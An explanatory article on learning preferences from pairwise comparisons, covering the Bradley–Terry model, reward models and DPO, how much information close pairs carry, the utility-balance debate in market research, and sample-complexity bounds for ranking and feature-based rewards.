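# Learning preferences from close pairwise comparisons, and what explanations add

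## What does a pairwise comparison record, and when is a pair close?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. Developers use it to train chatbots. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person or another AI model picks the better one, and training makes the language model more likely to write responses like the winner. Each choice between two responses is a pairwise comparison, and the result, usually just which response won, is a label. The approach works largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

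Researchers disagree about how much a learner can gain from labels on pairs whose two responses are almost equally good. These labels are noisy, since the same person may well answer differently the next day. It is also unclear whether one sentence explaining why a response won could replace many such labels.

A comparison from Lambert's book gives a sense of how little a label contains. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and keeps to the rule throughout. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", and none of its sentences starts with g. The first poem wins. (Lambert built the pair this way on purpose, by prompting a model once with the rule and once without it, and also thinks the second poem is the weaker one.)

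The training data then contains the prompt, the two poems and the fact that the first one won. It doesn't record whether the rule or the rhymes decided the comparison, whether the win was narrow, or whether either poem is any good. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. Some interfaces let labellers rate how strongly they prefer the winner. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, for example, but the developers still reduced the answers to a winner and a loser before training.

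### Reward gaps and the Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to quality, a learner needs an assumption that connects them. The usual one is that every response has a reward, a number that stands for how good it is in the eyes of the person whose preferences the learner is after. (Papers also say utility or score.) The reward gap, written Δ, is the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second; many papers call it the margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap alone determines how often the first response wins:

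$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

| Reward gap Δ | Chance that the first response wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 |

A pair is close when the reward gap Δ between its two responses is small, which makes the label nearly a coin toss. There is no agreed cut-off, but a pair with a gap of 0.2 is clearly close and one with a gap of 4 clearly isn't. For small gaps, the better response wins with probability roughly ½ + Δ/4, so halving the gap halves its edge over a coin toss.

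Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the winning chances the same, so comparisons within a prompt can't show how good its responses are in absolute terms. The unit of reward also depends on how consistent the labeller is. If a careful labeller picks response A over response B 88 times in a hundred and a hurried one picks it 73 times, the model assigns a reward gap of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, though the texts are identical. How close a pair is therefore depends on the labeller as well as the two texts.

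In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure the distance between two items from the inconsistency of people's judgments. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* begins with the observation that someone who compares the same two weights or handwriting specimens on successive occasions gives different answers. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces a fluctuating impression, normally distributed around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever impression is higher at that moment. The distance between the two typical values can then be calculated from the proportion of wins. The method doesn't require a right answer against which to check the judgments. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone described the proportions as "merely proportions of similar judgments".

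Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the interest in paired comparisons to sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and judge more easily with few samples in front of them. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same formula for chess in the late 1920s, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, describe the 1952 paper as an independent rediscovery. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve where the common version of Thurstone's model uses a normal one. The two usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them matters little for what follows.

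These models assume that one number per response, its reward, is enough to describe people's preferences. This assumption fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock–paper–scissors, because no set of rewards can reproduce those choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses this limitation.

### How labels train a language model

Bradley and Terry gave every item its own number. This doesn't work for chatbots, because almost every response is new. Developers instead train a reward model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces the score.

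Training goes through the labelled pairs. The reward model scores both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the actual winner would win. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of this probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the reward model scores the winner 1 above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the winner scores 1 below the loser, it is 1.31. Each update raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. After this training, the language model generates new responses and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

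Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the drift penalty. The language model that best trades reward against the penalty gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where β sets how heavy the penalty is. Turning this around expresses the reward through the probabilities:

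$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The last term would take a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap. The gap then depends only on the language model's probabilities, and putting it into the loss above lets the language model train on the pairs directly. An update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

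In both methods, the standard loss treats a narrow win the same as a decisive one. The learner can infer that a pair is close only from other labels on the same pair or on similar pairs.

### Three things a learner might be after

"Learning a preference" can mean several different tasks, and a number of labels that is enough for one may be far too few for another. Sample complexity is the number of labels that suffices, or is required, to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. To use this definition, we have to specify what accuracy means for the task.

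In the narrowest task, the learner collects repeated labels on one given pair of responses and has to name the one with the higher reward. Bradley treats these labels as independent tosses of a biased coin. Sample complexity is then the number of labels the learner needs to name the right response with, say, 95% probability. It grows as the gap between the two rewards shrinks, and when the gap is zero there is no right response.

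Developers mostly care about predicting labels on pairs the learner has never seen. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures success as the share of new pairs for which the learned scores and the true rewards agree on which response is better. Sample complexity is the number of training labels needed for this share to reach a target, say 90%, with a stated confidence. The target has to be defined for a particular population of prompts and responses, and the number of labels needed can vary greatly between populations. Matching the true order is also different from matching individual labels, because on pairs with a gap of 0.2, even a learner with perfectly accurate rewards matches only 55% of single labels. A low score on such pairs may therefore reflect noise in the test labels, and it doesn't show that similar pairs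 are useless for training.

The most demanding task is recovering the reward itself. Labels don't determine its overall level, so only the reward gaps can be recovered. Accuracy here means that the estimated gaps are numerically close to the true ones, for instance that their average squared error is below some bound. Sample complexity is the number of labels needed to reach that accuracy.

As Pukdee and colleagues point out, an estimated reward gap has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true gap, so accurate estimates of the gaps also give the correct order. But a learner can get the order right and still estimate the gaps badly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.2 and 4, and a learner scores them 0, 1 and 2. These scores order every pair correctly, but they give the middle response a 73% chance of beating the worst one, when the true chance is 55%, and the best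 response an 88% chance of beating the worst, when the true chance is 98%.

Knowing the order of several responses is enough to pick the best one. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the size of the gap Δ also matters, because the relative probability of two responses changes by a factor of e^(Δ/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A learner that exaggerates a small gap will make the language model favour one of two nearly equal responses much more than the person would want.

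### Close in reward, close in wording

People also call two responses close when their texts are similar, which is different from being close in reward. Two poems about a goldfish can be equally good and share almost no words. But if someone asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, two otherwise identical answers might say 4 grams and 40 grams. Their texts differ by one character, but the reward gap is very large, at least for a labeller who notices the extra zero.

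The two properties do often go together. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two answers that were very close in content, as an example of how noisy preference data can be. But a method that selects pairs by similarity of wording doesn't thereby select pairs with small reward gaps. Similar wording can even make a comparison more informative, since fewer differences remain that could account for the result. (Pairs that someone made by editing one response into another raise a separate doubt, about whether the Bradley–Terry model fits them at all.)

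### Why labels split evenly

Researchers observe how the labels split between the two options, not the reward gap itself. A close pair should produce an even split, but other situations also produce one.

The simplest reason a pair looks close is indifference, where the labeller considers both responses and finds them equally good. Inattention can also make a pair look close, and if the labeller guesses on every question, every pair does. If the labeller guesses on half of all questions, the better response in a pair with a true gap of 4 is chosen 74% of the time instead of 98%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 under the Bradley–Terry model.

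Disagreement between people is harder to spot, because each person may be quite sure. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. According to the fitted strengths, one judge would choose the first diet over the third about 10% of the time, and the other about 76%. Pooling their choices gives 43%, which looks like a fairly close pair. A test on the pooled data found no sign that the diets differed (a chi-square of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom), and Bradley attributed the apparent effect of diet to the judges' disagreement. The sample is tiny, but pooling could hide disagreement among thousands of labellers in the same way.

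Finally, a person may be unable to rank the options. One response might be kinder and the other more candid, with no way to weigh kindness against candor. A small improvement to one response can distinguish this from indifference. If a minor slip in one response is corrected, a person who was indifferent will now prefer that response, while a person who couldn't rank the two may still be unable to.

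Some recent experiments on language models allow for this difference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models facing a moral dilemma choose either action, answer that both were equal, or answer that it depends, but excluded both kinds of neutral answer from its rankings. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to compare bundles of items based on a ranking of the single items. If someone ranks a above b, b above c and c above d, that doesn't settle whether they would take a and d together over b and c, so the right answer is "can't decide". The models showed a bias towards the bundle with the highest-ranked item. An AI labeller with this bias would label an unrankable pair confidently and consistently, so its labels wouldn't show the even split that should serve as a warning.

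These cases need different remedies. If the gap is small but real, collecting more labels will eventually show which response is better. If the labeller is guessing, a more attentive labeller would help much more than extra labels from the same one. Disagreement between labellers can be detected only if the data records who gave each label. If the labeller is truly indifferent or the options can't be ranked, more labels won't identify a better response because there isn't one.

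### What an explanation is

An explanation is a statement in ordinary language of why one response is preferred. Papers also call it a rationale, justification, reason or critique. For the goldfish poems it might read: "The first is better because every sentence starts with g, as the prompt asked."

The explanation names a feature, a property of a response that may affect its reward. The two poems differ in many features, such as rhyme, imagery and length, and the label alone is consistent with a preference based on any of them. A learner with only labels would need more pairs that differ in some of these features but not others before it could tell which one mattered. With the explanation, it has a candidate after one comparison, provided the labeller's stated reason was the real one.

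## How much does one label on a close pair tell a learner?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a close pair gives a learner very little evidence about which response is better, but about as much evidence as a single label can give about the size of the gap. Whether a close pair is worth asking about therefore depends on what the learner is trying to find out.

### Which response is better

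Suppose a learner knows that two responses differ in reward by Δ, but not which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins with probability p, and the worse one with probability 1 − p. A response is therefore p/(1 − p) = e^Δ times as likely to win if it is better than if it is worse, so each label multiplies the odds that its winner is the better response by e^Δ. This factor is 7.4 for a gap of 2, but only 1.22 for a gap of 0.2. At the smaller gap, the next label may well cancel the first, because the worse response wins 45% of the time.

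The average progress per label is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two hypotheses apart. On a logarithmic scale, a win for the better response moves the odds by Δ towards the truth, and an upset moves them by Δ away from it. The average is

$$D = p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\Delta = \Delta \tanh(\Delta/2),$$

which is about Δ²/2 when the gap is small. The square appears because a small gap hurts twice. Each label moves the odds by less, and it moves them in the right direction only slightly more often than in the wrong one.

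The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/Δ², as majority voting illustrates. After n labels on a close pair, the better response should lead by about nΔ/2 wins, while chance typically shifts the lead by about √n. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the expected lead has to be about 1.64 times the typical shift, which gives n ≈ 10.8/Δ². That is about 270 labels for a gap of 0.2 and about 1,080 for a gap of 0.1. The approximation breaks down for wide gaps, but the exact calculation is easy to do by hand in those cases. With a gap of 2, the majority of three labels is right 96% of the time.

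*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses the divergence to derive a lower bound on the labels needed by any method that works from a fixed number of independent labels. At a gap of 0.2 and an error rate of 5%, the bound is 82 labels, well below the 270 that majority vote needs. The bound is loose, because majority vote is already the best rule for a fixed number of labels in this simple problem. But the bound also grows as 1/Δ², so the labels needed by any such method must grow at least that fast. Stopping early reduces the average number of labels. If the gap is known to be 0.2, a learner can stop as soon as one response leads by 15 wins, and it will be right 95% of the time after about 136 labels on average.

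The information in a label can also be measured in bits. A learner with no idea which response is better needs one bit to be certain. One label supplies 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, a measure of how unpredictable the coin is. This is about 0.47 bits at a gap of 2 and about 0.007 bits at a gap of 0.2.

All of this assumes that the size of the gap is known and only its direction is unknown. In practice, both are usually unknown. Suppose 100 labels on a pair split 52 to 48. This result is compatible with a gap of 0.2 in either direction, so the labels don't identify the winner with any confidence. But they do show that the gap is small, almost certainly below 0.6 whichever response is ahead.

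### How large the gap is

The usual measure for this second task is Fisher information. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, defines it as the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, with the sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{I}(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\partial^2}{\partial \Delta^2} \log P(\text{label} \mid \Delta)\right] = p(1-p)$$

The log-likelihood measures how probable each possible gap makes the observed labels. The more sharply this curve bends around its peak, the narrower the range of gaps that fit the labels well, and the more precise the estimate. The Cramér–Rao bound makes this link between curvature and precision exact. With n labels on a pair, no unbiased estimate of the gap can have a standard error below 1/√(n·p(1−p)).

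The product p(1−p) is largest when the two responses have equal rewards, where it equals 0.25. At a gap of 4 it is 0.018, about 14 times smaller, because the same increase in the gap changes the win rate much less when the gap is already large. If the gap rises from 0 to 1, the better response's share of wins goes from 50% to 73%, a change that a few dozen labels can reveal. If the gap rises from 4 to 5, the share goes only from 98.2% to 99.3%. When the gap is this large, nearly all of the evidence about its size comes from the rare upsets, in which the worse response wins. Estimating a gap of 4 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 1,400 labels, and only about 25 of them will be upsets.

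| Reward gap Δ | Bits about the winner, per label | Labels for a majority that is right 95% of the time | Fisher information about the gap, per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | about 270 | 0.248 | about 100 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 11 | 0.197 | about 130 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.105 | about 240 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.018 | about 1,400 |

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which offers little insight into how strong either player is. The game only confirms who is better, which everyone could have guessed. To place the champion on a scale, a learner should arrange games against other grandmasters.

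### Balanced in reward, different in features

So far the learner has studied one pair at a time, and spending 270 labels on a single pair would be extravagant if they taught it nothing about other pairs. Reward models are useful because they carry what they learn from one pair over to others through features. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features and the learner has to find the weights. If x is the list of differences between the two responses, feature by feature, and w is the list of weights, then the reward gap is w·x. The Fisher information that one label carries about the weights is now a matrix:

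$$\mathcal{I}(w) = p(1-p)\; x\,x^{\top}$$

The outer product xxᵀ is a table of the products of every two feature differences. The first factor is the same as before and is larger for pairs close in reward, while the second is larger for pairs whose features differ a lot.

To see how the factors interact, suppose there are two features, accuracy and warmth. The labeller gives each a weight of 1, but the learner doesn't know the weights.

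- Two responses make a trade-off: one scores 2 points higher on accuracy and 2 points lower on warmth. The reward gap is 0, and the information matrix is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

- Two near-duplicates make the same trade-off, but with differences of only 0.1. The reward gap is again 0, and the label is just as much of a coin toss, but every entry of the matrix is 400 times smaller.
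- One response is 2 points better on both features. The reward gap is 4, and every entry is about 14 times smaller in size than for the trade-off.

The trade-off is by far the most informative of these pairs to label, because its responses have similar rewards but very different features. If labellers mostly choose the accurate response, accuracy must weigh more than warmth. If they split evenly, the two weights must be about equal. The learner could in principle learn the same thing from the near-duplicates, but it would need 400 times as many labels to learn it equally well.

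A pair of identical responses is the limiting case. Each response is equally likely to be preferred, so p(1−p) is at its maximum, but every feature difference is zero, so the information matrix is zero too. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that comparing an alternative with itself gives no information. The advice to "ask about close pairs" is therefore incomplete, because a search for pairs with nearly equal scores will find near-duplicates as readily as real trade-offs unless it also looks at the features.

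The matrices of different pairs add up, so the labels don't have to come from the same pair. A hundred different trade-offs between accuracy and warmth, each labelled once, can show how the two weights compare about as well as a hundred labels on one of them. The learner does need pairs that differ in different ways, because a pair that trades accuracy against warmth provides no evidence about the weight of, say, length. (This is also why the number of labels needed for a whole reward function grows with the number of features.)

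The small final layer of a real reward model usually computes the score as a weighted sum of features the network has learned. Shen and colleagues apply the formula to these features. In their experiments, which used existing reward models in place of human labellers, a selection rule based on the matrix did better than always picking the closest pairs or always picking the pairs with the widest gaps.

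### The overall scale

A learner that sees only exact ties can work out the ratios between a labeller's weights, but not how large the weights are overall. If the weights for accuracy and warmth were both 3 instead of both 1, the reward gap on a perfectly balanced pair would still be 0 and labels would still split evenly, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves a gap of zero at zero. The learner therefore couldn't tell a labeller who is almost perfectly consistent on wide gaps from one who is close to guessing on everything.

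To learn the scale, the learner needs pairs with a clear but not overwhelming winner. Write s for an unknown number that multiplies every reward gap, so that the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sΔ)). When s is 1, one label carries this much Fisher information about s:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \Delta^2\, p(1-p)$$

The first factor grows with the gap, because a change of scale changes a wide gap more than a narrow one, while the second shrinks because the worse response wins less often. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ·tanh(Δ/2) = 2, which is solved by a gap of about 2.4. At that gap, the better response wins about 92% of the time.

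A label gives the most information about the scale at a gap of about 2.4, and the amount falls faster at smaller gaps than at larger ones. At a gap of 4, a label gives about two-thirds as much information as at the peak, but at a gap of 0.2 it gives about 1/44 as much. To estimate the scale with a standard error of 10%, a learner needs about 230 labels at a gap of 2.4, about 350 at a gap of 4 and about 10,000 at a gap of 0.2.

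The same quantity appears in Xing's analysis, which multiplies the reward gap by a number that describes how well the labeller notices the difference. Xing shows that a learner can't separate this number from the gap using a single pair, because only their product affects the labels. Labels can reveal the scale only if the learner already knows from another source how the gaps compare with one another.

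When the reward depends on only one feature, learning its weight is the same problem as learning the scale. Both responses in a balanced pair then have the same amount of the feature, so the label teaches the learner nothing about the weight. The best pair has a reward gap of 2.4. As the number of features grows, two responses can differ in more ways and still have equal reward, so balanced pairs can teach the learner more of what it needs to know.

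### Whose uncertainty counts

So far, "close" has meant that the labeller sees the two responses as about equally good. But a learner doesn't have access to the true rewards, so it can only choose pairs that it predicts are close. It may predict 50–50 for a pair because the responses really are about equally good, or because it hasn't yet learned what the labeller cares about.

The information a label provides can differ by a factor of more than 100 between these two situations. Suppose a learner is certain that the gap is 4 but has no idea in which direction. It predicts 50–50, and a single label provides 0.87 bits. A learner that is certain the gap is 0.2, again in an unknown direction, also predicts 50–50, but the label provides only 0.007 bits.

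Stanford's slides express the information in a label as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the rewards. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the label. The second is large when the labeller is choosing almost at random, and learning more about the rewards wouldn't remove that uncertainty. The best question is therefore one that the labeller finds easy but whose answer the learner can't predict. In Xing's extreme case, where the labeller is completely inattentive, the labels are as random as fair coin flips and carry no information about the reward.

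If labels had no noise, the second term would always be zero and only the learner's uncertainty would count. Each label would rule out every reward function that predicted the other winner. A learner with 1,024 possible reward functions could pick a pair on which half of them favour the first response and half the second. Either label would leave 512, and ten such labels would leave only one. If instead 1,014 of the 1,024 agreed on a pair, its label would usually eliminate only the other ten.

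Stanford's slides use binary search to find out how a practitioner weighs one kind of error against another, such as missed diseases against false alarms. The practitioner says which of two classifiers they prefer, and each answer halves the range in which the weight can lie. Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes only three or four more questions.

Such a search closes in on pairs between which the labeller is indifferent. If accuracy and warmth are worth the same to the labeller, for example, the last questions are about nearly even trade-offs between them. A labeller without noise would still answer correctly, but under the Bradley–Terry model the answers become almost random just when the search depends on their accuracy. Estimating the gap on a nearly balanced pair with a standard error of ε takes about 4/ε² labels, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times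 as many. Close pairs therefore help most when the labeller is very consistent, and they lose much of their advantage as noise increases.

### The dispute over utility balance in market research

Market researchers debated the use of close pairs long before chatbots were trained. In conjoint analysis, a company shows people hypothetical products, such as laptop bags with different features and prices, and infers from their answers how much they value each feature. Under the principle of "utility balance", the researcher should choose products that are about equally attractive to show together, so that the answer isn't obvious in advance.

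Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, argued for giving respondents choices between closely matched options. Earlier researchers usually built their questionnaires as if every feature were worth nothing, so they couldn't tell which choices would be lopsided. Huber and Zwerina used rough prior guesses about the features' values to match the options more evenly. Across five questionnaires, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50%. The reduction was smaller when the guesses were badly wrong, but still substantial.

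Huber and Zwerina traded balance off against three older principles: features should vary independently of one another, each level of a feature should appear equally often, and the options in a question should overlap as little as possible. Under the last principle, even a balanced pair should differ in its features. Hauser and Toubia later reported that one of the improved questionnaires had 11 balanced pairs out of 15, while the conventional version had none.

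The challenge came from *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005), which found several problems with a widely used program. The program used a respondent's earlier answers to choose each new question, always looking for two products that seemed nearly equal in value. It then asked the respondent to rate how strongly they preferred one of them, not just to choose.

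One was an upward bias in the estimates. In a simulation with 1,000 respondents and 20 questions each, the program's questions led to an estimate of 11.8 for a feature whose true value was 10, and of 111.6 for one whose true value was 100. All the estimates were too high, the small ones by a larger percentage. Hauser and Toubia attribute this to a winner's curse. The program picks the pair that looks closest, but a pair often looks closest because of errors in the earlier answers, so the true gap tends to be wider than it seemed. The next answer then differs from what the program's estimates predicted, and the program tends to over-correct them upwards. When Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but drew fresh random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared.

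In the simulations, the questions were also 26.5% less statistically efficient than a fixed questionnaire in which features varied independently. Harder questions did not make people answer more carefully, though some researchers had hoped they would. In a survey about laptop bags, the estimated error in people's answers was 16% larger for the program's questions than for the fixed ones. Hauser and Toubia thought these effects were modest in practice, about the size of the ordinary error in people's answers, and would change only decisions that were already finely balanced.

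Most of the apparent conflict with Huber and Zwerina comes from a difference in the type of answer. When people rate the strength of their preference, the standard analysis assumes that answers are equally noisy on close and lopsided pairs. The factor p(1−p) then drops out of the information matrix, leaving only xxᵀ. Balance no longer adds information, but it still makes the overall scale harder to estimate, and Hauser and Toubia show that estimation fails when ratings are perfectly balanced. When people only choose, the factor p(1−p) remains and makes balanced pairs more informative. Hauser and Toubia conclude that utility balance appears to help with choice questions, and they found no significant bias in simulations of one adaptive method for such questions.

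Even for choices, the two-option question with the most total information is always somewhat unbalanced, according to a calculation in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* (2004). Widening a feature difference increases the information even if it makes the pair slightly less balanced, but beyond a certain point the loss of balance removes more information than the extra difference adds. The appendix also proves that the best question moves closer to balance as people's answers become more accurate. This fits with the noise-free case, where even the narrowest gap gives a reliable answer.

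Liu and colleagues (2007) replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* that the likelihood function contains all the relevant information in the collected data, so an analysis based on the likelihood can ignore how the questions were chosen. In *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) reviewed a literature that was still divided and extended the analysis to choices. They concluded that the estimates converge on the true values if the first questions don't depend on the person's preferences and the analysis uses all of the data. Discarding the early answers, on which the later questions were based, prevents this convergence. Because convergence concerns large samples, the result is compatible with the bias that Hauser and Toubia saw after 20 questions.

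By 2008, utility balance had a smaller role in the designs that Scarpa and Rose favoured in their review, *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*. They judge a questionnaire by the errors it is expected to produce in the final estimates, which takes both balance and feature differences into account. They also calculate a balance score from 0 to 100%, but only to catch questions in which one option is so much better that nobody would choose the other.

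These calculations all assume that the questionnaire affects the precision of the estimates but not people's behaviour. Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*. In four data sets, they checked how often a simple weighting of features could reproduce all of a person's choices. Their results suggest that the questionnaire can influence how people answer. They compared whole designs and didn't isolate the effect of balance, so a run of close pairs may still make people more careful or more careless than the formula assumes.

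## How many comparisons does it take to learn a preference?

Preference datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair, so a learner has to combine labels from many pairs. The number of labels needed depends on how many unknown quantities determine the rewards and how well the compared pairs cover them.

In passive learning, the learner doesn't choose which pairs people label. Theorists prove upper and lower bounds on how many labels it needs. An upper bound shows that some method reaches a stated accuracy with a certain number of labels, and a lower bound shows that no method can reach it with fewer than a certain number. An upper bound may be far higher than the number actually needed, so a large upper bound alone doesn't show that the task is hard.

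### Ranking a fixed set of responses

Suppose there are d responses, each with its own unknown reward and no features to connect them. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that after n labels, the average squared error of the estimated gaps, taken over the pairs in the data, is of order

$$\frac{d}{n}$$

The upper bound holds for maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. The lower bound holds for every method and differs from the upper bound only by a constant factor. Both bounds assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model or a closely related one, that the rewards lie within a known range, and that the pairs were chosen in advance.

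This rate covers only the pairs that people compared. The error on other pairs depends on how well the comparisons link the responses, which is called connectivity. If nobody has compared responses from two groups with each other, the labels contain no information about which group is better. A few comparisons between the groups fix this in principle, but the estimates may still be poor.

The table shows what Fisher information implies for 100 responses with nearly equal rewards and 10,000 labels, spread evenly over the compared pairs.

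| Which pairs people compare | Labels per pair | Typical error on a compared pair | Error on the worst-linked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One central response with each of the others | 101 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Each response with the next one in a chain | 101 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, plus one link | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The typical error on a compared pair is the same in every design, as the d/n rate predicts. When people compare every pair, two labels per pair give the precision that would take about 100 labels on a pair studied alone, because comparisons with the other 98 responses provide indirect evidence. In the chain, errors add up from one pair to the next, so the gap between the two ends is almost unknown. In the last design, the estimate of how the groups compare depends on only about four labels.

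Shah and colleagues derived the same pattern for large sets. In the best designs, the squared error summed over all responses is of order d²/n. For a chain or two barely linked groups, they showed that the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n and at most of order d⁴/n, so the exact rate remains open. A sparse design, in which each response is compared with only a few others, can do as well as comparing every pair, up to a constant factor, provided that no large group is nearly cut off from the rest.

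If a researcher compares only neighbours in a rough ranking, the pairs will be close, but the comparisons will form a chain. Each label will be very informative about the gap between its two responses, while the distance between good and bad responses will stay uncertain. Longer-range comparisons fix this only if their results aren't nearly certain in advance. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows without limit if rewards can be arbitrarily far apart, because the learner then has to estimate tiny probabilities that the worse response wins.

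### Rewards built from features

Since almost every chatbot response is new, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume instead that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Leaving out a small regularisation term, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated gaps on the training pairs is at most

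$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}$$

Here C is a constant, the feature vectors have length at most L, and the weight vector has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. Doubling the number of features requires about twice as many labels, and halving the error requires four times as many. The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the formula.

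If all the training pairs are close, the Fisher information gives an average squared error of about 4d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. Reaching a typical error of 0.2 then takes about 100 labels per feature. With 2,048 features, the size of the last layer in one small Llama model, that is about 205,000 labels.

The constant γ is the Fisher information p(1−p) at a gap of LB. (Two rewards of size LB can differ by 2LB, and the paper uses 2LB in its corresponding result for rankings of several responses.) γ shrinks roughly as e^(−LB), as does the probability that the lower-reward response is preferred. Because a dataset could consist entirely of pairs with very wide gaps, the proof uses the lowest possible information for every label.

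Since the formula contains γ², raising LB from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of labels in the guarantee by about 35. At LB = 10, the number is about 30 million times what it would be if every pair were an exact tie. Part of this increase comes from the proof, since for large datasets the Fisher information gives a penalty of at most 1/γ instead of 1/γ². But if a dataset contained only lopsided pairs, the number of labels needed to estimate the gaps would still grow exponentially with their width. Close pairs are the favourable case in this respect, although including them in a dataset does not lower the bound.

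Small errors on the training pairs don't guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which a learner fits the rewards by maximum likelihood and picks the response with the highest estimate. On average, its choice falls at least 0.1 short of the best reward, however many labels it has. This happens because a response that the data hardly cover can get a high estimate by chance. If the learner lowers its estimates for poorly covered responses, the shortfall in this example shrinks as 1/√n. They also prove a lower bound of order √(d/n) on the shortfall when the data cover the best responses reasonably well. The exponential factor appears only in the upper bound.

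Developers often sample several responses to a prompt and use each in more than one pair. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed random pairs from a pool of N items, where the same item can appear in several pairs. They show that if the features are normally distributed and the pool is large enough, on the order of dN·log³N/ε² comparisons are enough to estimate the weights to within an error of ε, up to a common scale factor. This is an upper bound for one simple estimator, so it doesn't show that reusing responses makes the number of labels needed grow with N.

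### When only a few features matter

A person choosing a phone may care about price and camera quality and ignore hundreds of other attributes. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study the case in which only k of the d features have a non-zero weight, and the learner doesn't know which. The best possible average squared error on the training pairs is then of order

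$$\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{d}{k}$$

compared with d/n when every feature may matter. For 5 relevant features out of 1,000, k·log(d/k) is about 26, so the learner needs roughly 38 times fewer labels, ignoring constants.

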